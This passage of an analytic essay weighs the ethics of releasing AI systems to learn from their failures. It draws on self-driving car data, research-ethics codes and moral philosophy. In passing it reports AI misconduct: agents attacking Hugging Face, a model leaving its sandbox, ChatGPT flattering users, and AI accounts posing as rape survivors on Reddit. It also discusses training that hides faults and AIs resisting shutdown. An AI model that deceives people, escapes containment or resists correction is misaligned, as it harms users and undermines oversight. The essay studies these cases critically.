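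Defenders of wide release can reply that the most important failures may be much rarer than one in 10,000 uses. The number of uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure is roughly three divided by the failure's rate, so a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses requires about 300 million uses.

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before its maker could be 95% confident that it was less deadly than human drivers. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that test cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they were reliable. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could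 not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

This reply is sound for harms that are bounded. A developer that uses a system enough to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular kind of failure should expect about three such failures, however rare they are. If each failure kills one person, three deaths in 300 million uses may be far fewer than the system prevents. But after a catastrophe, the developer would have no chance to observe a second or third. Nor can any developer establish by experience that e is below one in ten million, because that would take about 30 million comparable releases without a catastrophe.

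Small tests also miss slow damage to society. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people's minds took decades and a large population to show, so a laboratory trial could not have revealed them. If an AI system gradually weakened people's judgement, the harm might be just as hard to detect in a trial.

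Wentworth offers leaded petrol as a case where trial and error failed, so it is hard to use in defence of wide release. Large-scale use eventually revealed the damage, but only by causing it. Researchers can also study large-scale effects without exposing everyone. If every school in a country adopts an AI tutor in the same year, nobody can tell whether the tutor caused a later fall in reading scores. But if half the school districts wait five years, researchers can compare the two groups.

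### Do the lessons carry over?

In the invented example, release beats no release as long as t, the chance that the lesson carries over, is above 1.25%. Several alignment researchers doubt that lessons from weak systems will help much when it matters most, so even this seemingly low threshold may not be met.

Wentworth observes that most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that if alignment can be solved this way, humanity probably survives, so the danger lies mostly in the cases where this method fails. He thinks researchers should focus on those cases.

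The condition can fail when training hides problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks that training an AI on human approval has a similar effect, because it removes the faults people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Such training lowers q while making the system's record look better.

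Trial and error can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly in every test, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it can be turned into a bomb. Trial and error can reveal failures that occur during testing, but it doesn't show testers which other questions to ask.

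The incidents of 2026 only partly support Wentworth's first worry. OpenAI's agents discussed their attack on Hugging Face openly, so training had not hidden the problem. That is reassuring about the failures that were discovered, but we can't infer from it how many others went undetected.

Wentworth's argument also limits when D can be large. If trial and error works well for alignment, the developer would probably have found the problem in time without this release, so D is small. If trial and error fails, the lesson doesn't carry over. D is large only if trial and error works but the developer is short of time.

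Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that researchers can learn many details about weak AI systems, but argue that systems weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. Developers would have to foresee and deal with all of these differences well in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature science, and wildly unrealistic for AI, because developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand how they work inside.

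OpenAI's view that progress is continuous does not fully answer this. Yudkowsky and Soares say their concern doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Capabilities can rise smoothly while the consequences of failure change abruptly. An AI that can just barely prevent people from shutting it down may be very similar to one that almost can, but people can correct only the weaker one. However, Yudkowsky and Soares do not show that the two would behave differently in most respects. If the weaker one already has the faults that matter, studying it could reveal them.

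This points to a trade-off between t and e. A system that is far too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe to release, but its lessons are less likely to apply to a dangerous one. As systems become more powerful, t rises because they resemble the dangerous system more closely, but e rises too. The developer therefore can't assume that a system will be both as relevant as a near-dangerous one and as safe as a weak one.

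Some researchers agree that the first critical attempt has to succeed but argue that it is possible to learn from earlier work. They can deliberately build small models that show a particular alignment failure, test methods for reading a model's internal workings, and check the parts of a larger system after replacing the dangerous components with harmless stand-ins. On this view, the main problem is institutional. Nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a more powerful system, so it may go ahead before it has fully learned these lessons.

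This is a good reply to the claim that t is zero, and Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training tasks is the kind of work it describes. But the argument is a weak defence of releasing systems to the public. If carefully designed experiments can teach lessons that carry over, they are another substitute for exposing the public, so a release adds less.

Developers could at least start to estimate t. Before testing a new model, a company could write down which failures it expects based on the previous one and which of its fixes it expects to keep working, then publish how often it was right. A poor record would be a strong reason to doubt that the lessons will carry over to a system beyond human control, though a good record would not prove that they will.

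### What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars allow a version of this calculation with real data. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the US policy institute RAND, describes a model by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The model compares releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

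In Kalra and Groves's early scenario, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve with experience, are about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of the miles driven in the United States after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the delayed scenario, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them.

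The result supports the argument from learning less than it first appears to. The cars in the early scenario are already safer than the drivers they replace, so on average the release saves lives from the first day, even if nobody learns anything. The delayed cars also become nearly perfect, only about five years after the early ones do. Much of the gap of 520,000 lives must therefore come from having safer cars on the road for 20 more years. In the condition, B accounts for most of the result, and the scenario involves neither a catastrophe nor the doubtful step from a weak system to a much stronger one.

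RAND also says that there was no accepted way to tell, before a car's release, whether it was 10% safer than a human driver, and that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Kalra therefore thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

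The early scenario did not happen. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, rather than selling cars to consumers, and expanded it city by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

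These are the company's own calculations, but the crash reports are public and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The comparison is still imperfect because the human figures include people who are drunk or driving old cars, leave out freeways, and depend on Waymo's estimate of how many crashes go unreported. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Even so, the difference is too large for these problems to explain easily.

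There is less evidence that the cars have kept getting safer. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and the figure was the same 100 million miles later. The reduction in the most serious crashes rose from 92% to 95%, but these crashes are so rare that chance could explain the change. The figures could hide recent progress, because they are running totals and the mix of cities has changed. The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), shows that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew and drove more miles.

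Individual failures show more clearly how hard learning can be. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road. Nobody was hurt, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company restricted its whole fleet in bad weather the same day. But in May Waymo had to pause its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

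Something similar happened with roadworks. After cars drove into construction zones in the spring, Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. In November three cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, and California banned the company from its freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then halted freeway driving across the United States and issued another recall while still working on the repair. It said none of the incidents in closed lanes had caused a collision or an injury.

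In both cases the company noticed the failure and acted on it, but the problem came back. So q in the condition should be the chance that the developer repairs the failure, which is lower than the chance that it tries to. The lessons here only had to carry over to the same cars with new software. AI developers who rely on lessons from one model to protect people from a far more capable one are assuming that the lessons will carry over in a much harder case.

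The longest-running failure is that Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. After repeated violations in Austin, Texas, Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025, but by 1 December the city's school district had recorded the 20th violation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Almost a year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations they knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

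The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee the cars would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused. When asked about the federal investigation at the time, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That record is a good reason to let the cars drive in Austin, but it is an average over all hours and streets. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have lost only a small part of the benefit. Waymo already knew about the fault and could have tested the repair with a parked bus on a closed road.

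## Can people be made part of the test without agreeing to it?

The children who board school buses in Austin never agreed to help Waymo find out whether its repair worked. A hospital that wanted to expose the same children to a risk for research would normally need approval from an ethics committee and permission from their parents. Medical researchers have worked under rules like these for decades. Their research, like iterative deployment, exposes some people to risk so that others can benefit from the knowledge.

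### The rules for research on people

*The Nuremberg Code* came out of the trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Under its first point, the voluntary consent of the subject is "absolutely essential". Subjects must be free to refuse and must know enough about the purpose, method and hazards to make a real decision. Such consent is called informed consent, and it also requires that subjects be able to withdraw.

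The Code also limits what researchers may ask people to agree to. An experiment must be expected to produce useful results that no other method could provide. Researchers may not run one if they already have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when they are subjects themselves. They must also be ready to stop at any stage if continuing is likely to injure someone. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after its most serious alerts is similar to this last requirement.

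In the United States, a national commission set out broader principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979). Respect for persons requires informed consent and extra protection for people who can't decide for themselves. Beneficence requires researchers to minimise harm and maximise benefit, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. The commission cited the Tuskegee study as an example of injustice, because researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the project.

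The commission also cited the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that nobody should injure one person for the benefit of others. It replied that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which can put people at risk. It concluded that benefits to others can sometimes justify the risks of research, so long as researchers protect the subjects' rights. This gives some support to releasing AI systems early, but only if the developer protects the rights of the people it puts at risk.

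### Why product releases usually fall outside the rules

The commission's principles underlie the Common Rule, the main US regulations on human research. Before a study can begin, a committee called an institutional review board must check its risks, how it chooses subjects and how it will obtain their consent. But the rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and HHS says some privately funded company research falls outside it. Drug companies must follow similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration, but no equivalent agency covers chatbots.

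Another reason the Common Rule does not cover many company tests is that it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". In *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2018) explains that a company measuring its own product in order to improve it is doing quality improvement, which the rule does not cover even if the procedure is identical to one used in research. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 such experiments a year, and a user of Microsoft's Bing was typically in about 15 at once.

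US regulators considered extending the Common Rule to some privately funded research but left the proposal out of their 2017 revision, as Meyer's *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020) records. Microsoft and Fitbit have voluntarily sent some of their projects to outside review boards, and Facebook set up an internal review process.

The distinction between research and product improvement creates a problem for the argument for iterative deployment. Fixing a fault in a chatbot is product improvement, but a company that defends a release because the lessons will help make future, more powerful systems safe is appealing to knowledge that reaches well beyond the product. That is much closer to the purpose of research, and the Belmont commission held that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. A private company can still argue that its funding exempts it from the legal requirement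 for review, but it is harder to see why, morally, a developer should get credit for learning without taking on any of a researcher's duties.

In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because its problems might differ from those of medical research, and left the matter to a later body.

### Technology as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger took up the idea of engineering as a social experiment in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. In their account, a technology enters society before anyone knows its effects, and the people exposed to it are the subjects. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers need those people's informed consent.

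In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts the comparison but not the demand for individual consent. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and using what is learned to improve it. This is close to iterative deployment, so a supporter of that method could accept his conditions as a test.

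He gives several reasons why individual consent does not carry over from medicine. A developer may be unable to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if it could, requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. In a drug trial each volunteer mostly bears a separate risk, but an explosion at a chemical plant threatens the whole neighbourhood, including people who refused consent. Consent also has to be informed, and the necessary information about a new technology may not exist.

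Martin and Schinzinger proposed a way round the first problem. Developers would publish the information that a rational person would need, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel points out that they did not make clear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, one member can still block the test. If a majority is enough, some people are exposed against their will, and it is doubtful whether this is still consent.

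He therefore derives 16 conditions from the principles behind consent. The first seven concern non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning. They should then monitor the technology, contain its risks, expand its use gradually, and be able and willing to stop. They should also keep society from becoming locked in to the technology or less able to recover from surprises.

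Two conditions concern beneficence. It must be reasonable to expect some social benefit, and someone must be clearly responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. Neither requires a favourable ratio of benefit to risk, because calculating one takes knowledge nobody has about a new technology. A developer could therefore meet the first condition without knowing the probabilities needed to calculate expected lives saved.

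Four conditions protect autonomy in place of individual consent. Subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Three further conditions concern justice, because a majority could still approve sacrificing a few people for everyone else. Vulnerable people should be excluded, specially protected or given a particular benefit. Hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

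The table applies the conditions to the April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users and to OpenAI's limited internal use of the persistent model that left its sandbox.

| Condition | ChatGPT update, released to all users | Persistent model, limited internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Not met: written test conversations could have revealed the flattery | Partly met: longer tests might have revealed at least one failure |
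| 2. Monitoring, with privacy | Partly met: OpenAI measured approval but not flattery | Partly met: OpenAI added monitoring of whole sessions only later |
| 3. Able and willing to stop | Met: OpenAI began restoring the old version within days | Met: OpenAI paused access |
| 4. Risks contained | Not met: the update went to everyone | Mostly met: one posting reached the public |
| 5. Gradual expansion | Barely met: a small trial, then full release in two days | Met |
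| 6. No lock-in | Met: the old version was still available to OpenAI | Met |
| 7. Resilience preserved | Doubtful, if people come to rely on a flattering adviser | No sign of a problem |
| 8. Social benefit expected | Met, though one update adds little | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly met: testers' doubts did not stop the launch | Mostly met: one company ran the trial and stopped it |
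| 10. Subjects informed | Not met: users did not know of the testers' doubts | Presumably met for staff, but not for outsiders on the GitHub project |
| 11. Democratic approval | Not met | Not met |
| 12. Subjects have influence | Barely met: users could rate answers | Partly met: staff could report problems, but outsiders had no say |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met: users could leave ChatGPT but not keep the old version | Unclear for staff whose work involves the model |
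| 14. Vulnerable people protected | Not met: no launch test measured how the model flattered people in distress | Mostly met: the users were at work |
| 15. Fair distribution | Doubtful: people in distress faced the greatest risk | Mostly met: the company bore most of the risk |
| 16. Harm reversible or compensated | Partly met: OpenAI could restore the model but not undo users' decisions | Partly met: OpenAI closed the posting after others had seen it |

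The internal trial does much better on preventing harm, mainly because it exposed fewer people. It does no better on democratic approval, and the outsiders knew as little as ChatGPT's users did. But van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, so counting how many are met would be a mistake. Each is a duty that a stronger moral reason can override. For example, asking a parliament to approve every internal trial would be absurd.

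The right to withdraw works when a person bears a risk alone and can leave. When the risk is collective, one person can escape it only if the experiment stops for everyone, so a right to withdraw would give each person the veto that van de Poel wanted to avoid. People exposed to a collective risk can still be informed about the experiment and influence it, but someone else decides whether to approve it.

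### Two studies of people who did not know

For a week in January 2012, Facebook researchers, working with academics, hid some posts containing positive or negative words from the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread online. They measured the mood of what those people then wrote and found that emotions did spread, but the effect was small. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes the design and the outcry after the study was published in June 2014.

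The researchers replied that they had hidden only a tiny share of posts, that people could still find those posts on their friends' own pages, and that Facebook's software filtered the News Feed anyway. They were right about the filtering, though many users did not know about it. Facebook's terms of service included a clause on research to improve the site, and experts disagreed about whether it covered this study. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that informed consent requires at least a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact and a way to opt out without penalty, and that Facebook had not effectively provided these.

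Research ethics does not always require consent in advance, which weakens the case against Facebook. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) explains that US review boards can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform the subjects afterwards, which Facebook could at least have done. Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the Facebook study, later argued for telling people after such experiments because he thought it unrealistic to ask them first.

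Puschmann and Bozdag conclude that the dispute was less about the study's effects than about the unequal relationship between the company and its users. They compare what online companies commonly do with an earlier version of van de Poel's conditions, which still included informed consent. Companies rarely inform people. They approve their own experiments and start at a large scale, and subjects have no way to stop the experiments.

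The University of Zurich's experiment involved more serious deception. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. They used other AI models to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting histories, so that the replies could be tailored to them. The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

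Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. Sen and colleagues give a total of about 1,700. The AI claimed an identity of its own in 43% of the comments analysed, and every such claim was false. According to Sen and colleagues, the accounts posed as rape survivors and therapists, among others. Including comments that referred to someone else's identity raises the share to 67%. The AI appealed to personal experience, which it did not have, in 65% of the comments.

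These figures describe what the AI wrote, and Jaidka and Ahmed could not measure how many readers were distressed or changed an opinion because of a lie. But a person who confides in a supposed survivor of rape has an interest in knowing that no such survivor exists, whether or not the reply is helpful.

The researchers could also have learned something about this question from volunteers. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomised trial in which people who debated an AI that had personal information about them changed their minds more than people who debated a human. The best defence of the Zurich design is that such a trial cannot fully reproduce a live forum. But the extra realism came from deceiving people about who was speaking, and the researchers' draft paper was withdrawn after the outcry. Jaidka and Ahmed recovered some of what the experiment could teach from the public comments, without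 exposing anyone again.

### Substitutes for consent

Both disputes concerned people who had signed up for a website. Many people at risk from AI have not signed up for anything, so a developer that cannot get their consent needs another justification.

Terms of service are the weakest substitute for consent. Users seldom read them, and nobody would learn from a clause about "improving our services" that a new model might encourage an eating disorder. The Belmont commission required researchers to make sure that subjects understood what they were agreeing to, and to adapt their explanations to each person's abilities. A company does neither by having a 14-year-old tick a box. Terms of service also cannot establish the consent of third parties such as Hugging Face, which could not agree to an attack by accepting the terms of a product it was not using.

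On the hypothetical consent view, a developer may expose third parties to a risk if they would have agreed to it when asked. Most people would probably accept a tiny risk from driverless cars in return for safer roads. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The case for relying on hypothetical consent is strongest when the person can't be asked, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. A developer can usually ask at least a sample of the people it will expose. If it guesses their answer instead, it has an interest in concluding that they would agree. For young children, it has to guess what their parents would say, or what the children would say as adults, and those answers may differ.

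Democratic approval gives third parties a voice through their representatives, and it suits collective risks better than individual consent does. Its main weakness is that a national parliament can't approve risks on behalf of people abroad, while AI agents easily operate across borders. Children can't vote, so the approving body has to protect them deliberately. Approval also requires that somebody considered the risk, so the absence of a law against releasing a chatbot doesn't show that the public has accepted the risk.

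An opt-out helps only people who know there is something to opt out of. In 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that some employees would read users' notes to check its machine-learning features. Users could opt out, but after protests the company changed the policy so that staff could read only the notes of users who opted in, as Meyer describes. Pedestrians have no similar way to opt out of sharing the street with driverless cars.

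The school bus case in Austin shows how little these substitutes can achieve. The school district was close to the representative group that Martin and Schinzinger had in mind, since it knew the risk and was responsible for the children. Yet by the district's account, Waymo turned down its request for a pause. A representative's objection need not always be decisive, especially when a project benefits a whole city, but here the company running the test decided for itself whether the objection was decisive.

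### The European Union's consent rule

The EU has made informed consent a legal condition for some AI tests. Article 60 of its AI Act allows a provider to test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. These include systems for sorting job applicants, assessing students and evaluating loan applicants. The provider must submit a plan to a public authority for approval, but if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is generally considered approved. A test can last six months and be extended once by another six. The provider must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

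Article 61 lists what subjects must know before they agree, including the test's purpose and length, how to have a decision reversed, and their right to refuse. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not have any negative effect on the subjects.

Both articles belong to a chapter of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

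The EU AI Act's consent rule is the nearest thing in AI law to the Nuremberg Code, but it covers only a small part of the problem. It applies to tests of high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because hundreds of millions of people use it. The Act also defines a subject as someone who takes part in the test, which fits a job applicant better than a stranger whom the system affects indirectly. Most importantly, the rule covers only testing before a system goes on sale. A company that tests a hiring tool on 200 applicants under Article 60 must get their consent. Once it sells the tool to employers, the Act doesn't require anyone to get applicants' consent, even if there are 2 million of them. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a company that finds consent inconvenient has a reason to shorten the test and start selling.

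### The case for testing without asking

Meyer thinks people are often too suspicious of experiments and not suspicious enough of untested decisions. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent deadly infections, either by printing the steps on their badges or by hanging them on posters. Participants generally accepted either policy when it applied to every patient, but many objected when the director planned to assign patients to the two at random and then adopt whichever worked better.

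Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in nine areas, including the design of self-driving cars, and it was just as strong among people with more scientific knowledge. The pattern is hard to defend, because if the director may give every patient the badge policy without asking, then giving it to half of them cannot become wrong merely because someone compares the results. A director who picks a policy on a hunch is also experimenting on the patients, but nobody learns from it.

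When a company updates its chatbot for everyone at once, few people call it an experiment. If the company gave the update to a random 1% of users and compared them with the rest, it might face the outrage that Facebook did. Yet the comparison would expose far fewer people to the update and show much more clearly whether it did harm. Demanding consent only for the comparison pushes companies towards the more dangerous choice. Meyer argues that applying the Common Rule to company research would also lead firms to redesign their studies as quality improvement and publish less, so the public would know less about the effects of their products.

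This is a strong objection to any rule that treats a careful test more harshly than a careless launch, including the EU's consent rule. But the argument depends on both options being acceptable. Meyer herself thinks that random assignment raises a fairness problem when there is already good evidence that one option is worse, and an autonomy problem when people have a right to choose for themselves outside the experiment. The Zurich experiment fails by this standard because it would be wrong to send an AI that poses as a rape survivor to everyone on a forum, and measuring the result doesn't make it acceptable to send it to a few.

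Public objections may also be more sensible than they look. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found that people rated company experiments as no less acceptable than the worst policy being tested. So part of the anger at Facebook may have been about hiding friends' posts to change people's moods, whether or not anyone was collecting data. This finding conflicts with the other set of results, perhaps because the researchers asked their questions differently.

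A monitored release is better than an unmonitored one only if the company uses the results to benefit the people it studied. Meyer gives the example of Caesars, a casino company that wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if a slot machine kept 7% of their stakes instead of 5%. It put both kinds on the casino floor, found that customers played them equally often, and adopted the 7% machines throughout its casinos. The experiment was well designed, but the company used the results to take more of its customers' money. An AI company that tests which replies keep lonely users talking longest could learn just as much while harming those users.

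A company also usually has an alternative to launching an untested chatbot or testing it in secret. It can compare two versions among people who have agreed to try new ones. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to do this sometimes. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results will be less reliable, but the company can still catch the worst faults before it exposes anyone else. Such tests do less to protect third parties, who have not volunteered.

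## Is it wrong to put some people at risk for the safety of everyone?

People who never volunteered for a test may still have no complaint against it if the risk to them is small enough. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission before setting off, and few people think they should. Informed consent therefore can't settle every case, and moral philosophers have tried to explain when someone may impose a risk on others without asking.

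Suppose an AI company releases an agent whose failures could reach a million people, each of whom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. The company should expect about ten deaths. Nobody can tell in advance who will die, but the chance of no deaths is only about 1 in 22,000. The company also expects what it learns from the release to save 100 people from the failures of later systems.

### Adding up the outcomes

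Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and most weigh uncertain results by their probability, as the expected-value condition for release does. If no less harmful test would provide the same knowledge, they would approve the release, because it saves 100 lives and causes ten deaths. Who dies and who benefits makes no difference to them.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. The repairman would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. The alternative is to vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and ten if the gas is vented, so anyone who simply minimises expected deaths must send him in. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse, because sending the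 repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

A consequentialist can answer that the neighbours' lives matter too, even though nobody knows which of them would die. Minimising expected deaths also saves lives over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Hansson accepts this reasoning for frequent events such as road accidents, where chance evens out, but not for a unique event such as a nuclear war, because there is no long run in which the losses could even out.

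That limit affects the two sides of the million-person case differently. The company can be almost sure that its release will kill several people, but if the benefit is a very small reduction in the chance of a single catastrophe, the lessons will most likely save nobody.

### What each person could accept beforehand

Contractualists do not add up harms to different people. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong on this view because he would lose far more than any one of them, and their complaints cannot be added together.

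This idea is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, so they give a possible harm less weight the less likely it is. Ex post contractualists look at what happens to the people actually harmed.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) works through the choice for one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99. The calculation is the same for every child,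 so doctors who choose the second vaccine can tell each family that they chose what was best for their child.

On that scale, each person's expected loss from the AI release is 0.0001 points. If the million people are users and the agent improves each of their lives by more than that, an ex ante contractualist would allow the release. A reasonably useful product could do this. Its usefulness would then justify the release, whether or not anyone learns from its failures.

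Rüger objects that this reasoning makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass, and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the others, those 25 people survive but are permanently disfigured, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you must save that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest, so an ex ante contractualist must let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change whom you must save.

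Frick replies that the numbers count only because they affect each individual's prospects, which is different from adding up harms across people. He also limits how far ignorance can justify a choice. In a related vaccine case, the doctors need not find out which children the vaccine cannot help, because the test would cost more than anyone could fairly expect them to spend.

This limit matters for AI because a figure such as 1 in 100,000 is often an average. If all ten expected victims in a population of one million come from 1,000 people with a particular illness, each of those people has a 1 in 100 chance of dying and everyone else has none. Their complaint is a thousand times stronger than it would be if everyone faced the average risk. A company that could cheaply have discovered this has no excuse for relying on the average.

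### People who gain nothing from the release

The ex ante view is harder to defend when the million people are third parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology but lives under a flight path and is killed by debris from a plane. The doctors in Frick's case could tell every family that the vaccine was a good bet for their child. Nobody could honestly tell Jeb that air travel was a good bet for him, even before the accident, because he bears some of the risk and expects none of the benefit.

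An ex ante contractualist can still compare burdens. Jeb's risk is tiny, while people who want to fly would certainly lose something important if nobody could. A broader defence is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims, even when this creates small risks for others. But this principle could excuse almost any release of an AI system. Contractualists who rely on it also have to explain how they differ from utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare.

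Unlike airlines, AI developers can argue that the lessons of a release might make third parties safer too. However, a release can make the world safer and still be a bad bet for the people it puts at risk, because each person's share of that safety may be very small. If the lessons save 100 lives spread evenly among the 8 billion people alive, each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 80 million. The release raises the risk to each of the million people by 1 in 100,000, which is 800 times as much. To make the release a good bet for these people, the lessons alone would have to save about 80,000 lives. A more lenient test requires only that these people lose less, on balance, than each other person would lose without the release. To pass it, the lessons would still have to save more than 40,000 lives, whereas a consequentialist would accept the release if they saved more than ten.

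These thresholds also count against the ex ante view, since it's hard to believe that a company must give up the chance to save 20,000 people to spare ten. Frick faces a similar problem with a trapped miner, Jones. The mine's owners can either rescue him or spend the money on safety measures that would cut the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones because he has the strongest individual complaint, even though the safety measures would save two people in expectation. With 1,000 other miners, that number rises to 20. Frick's theory would still favor rescuing Jones, which he concedes goes too far, so he would count the greater loss of life as a separate moral reason.

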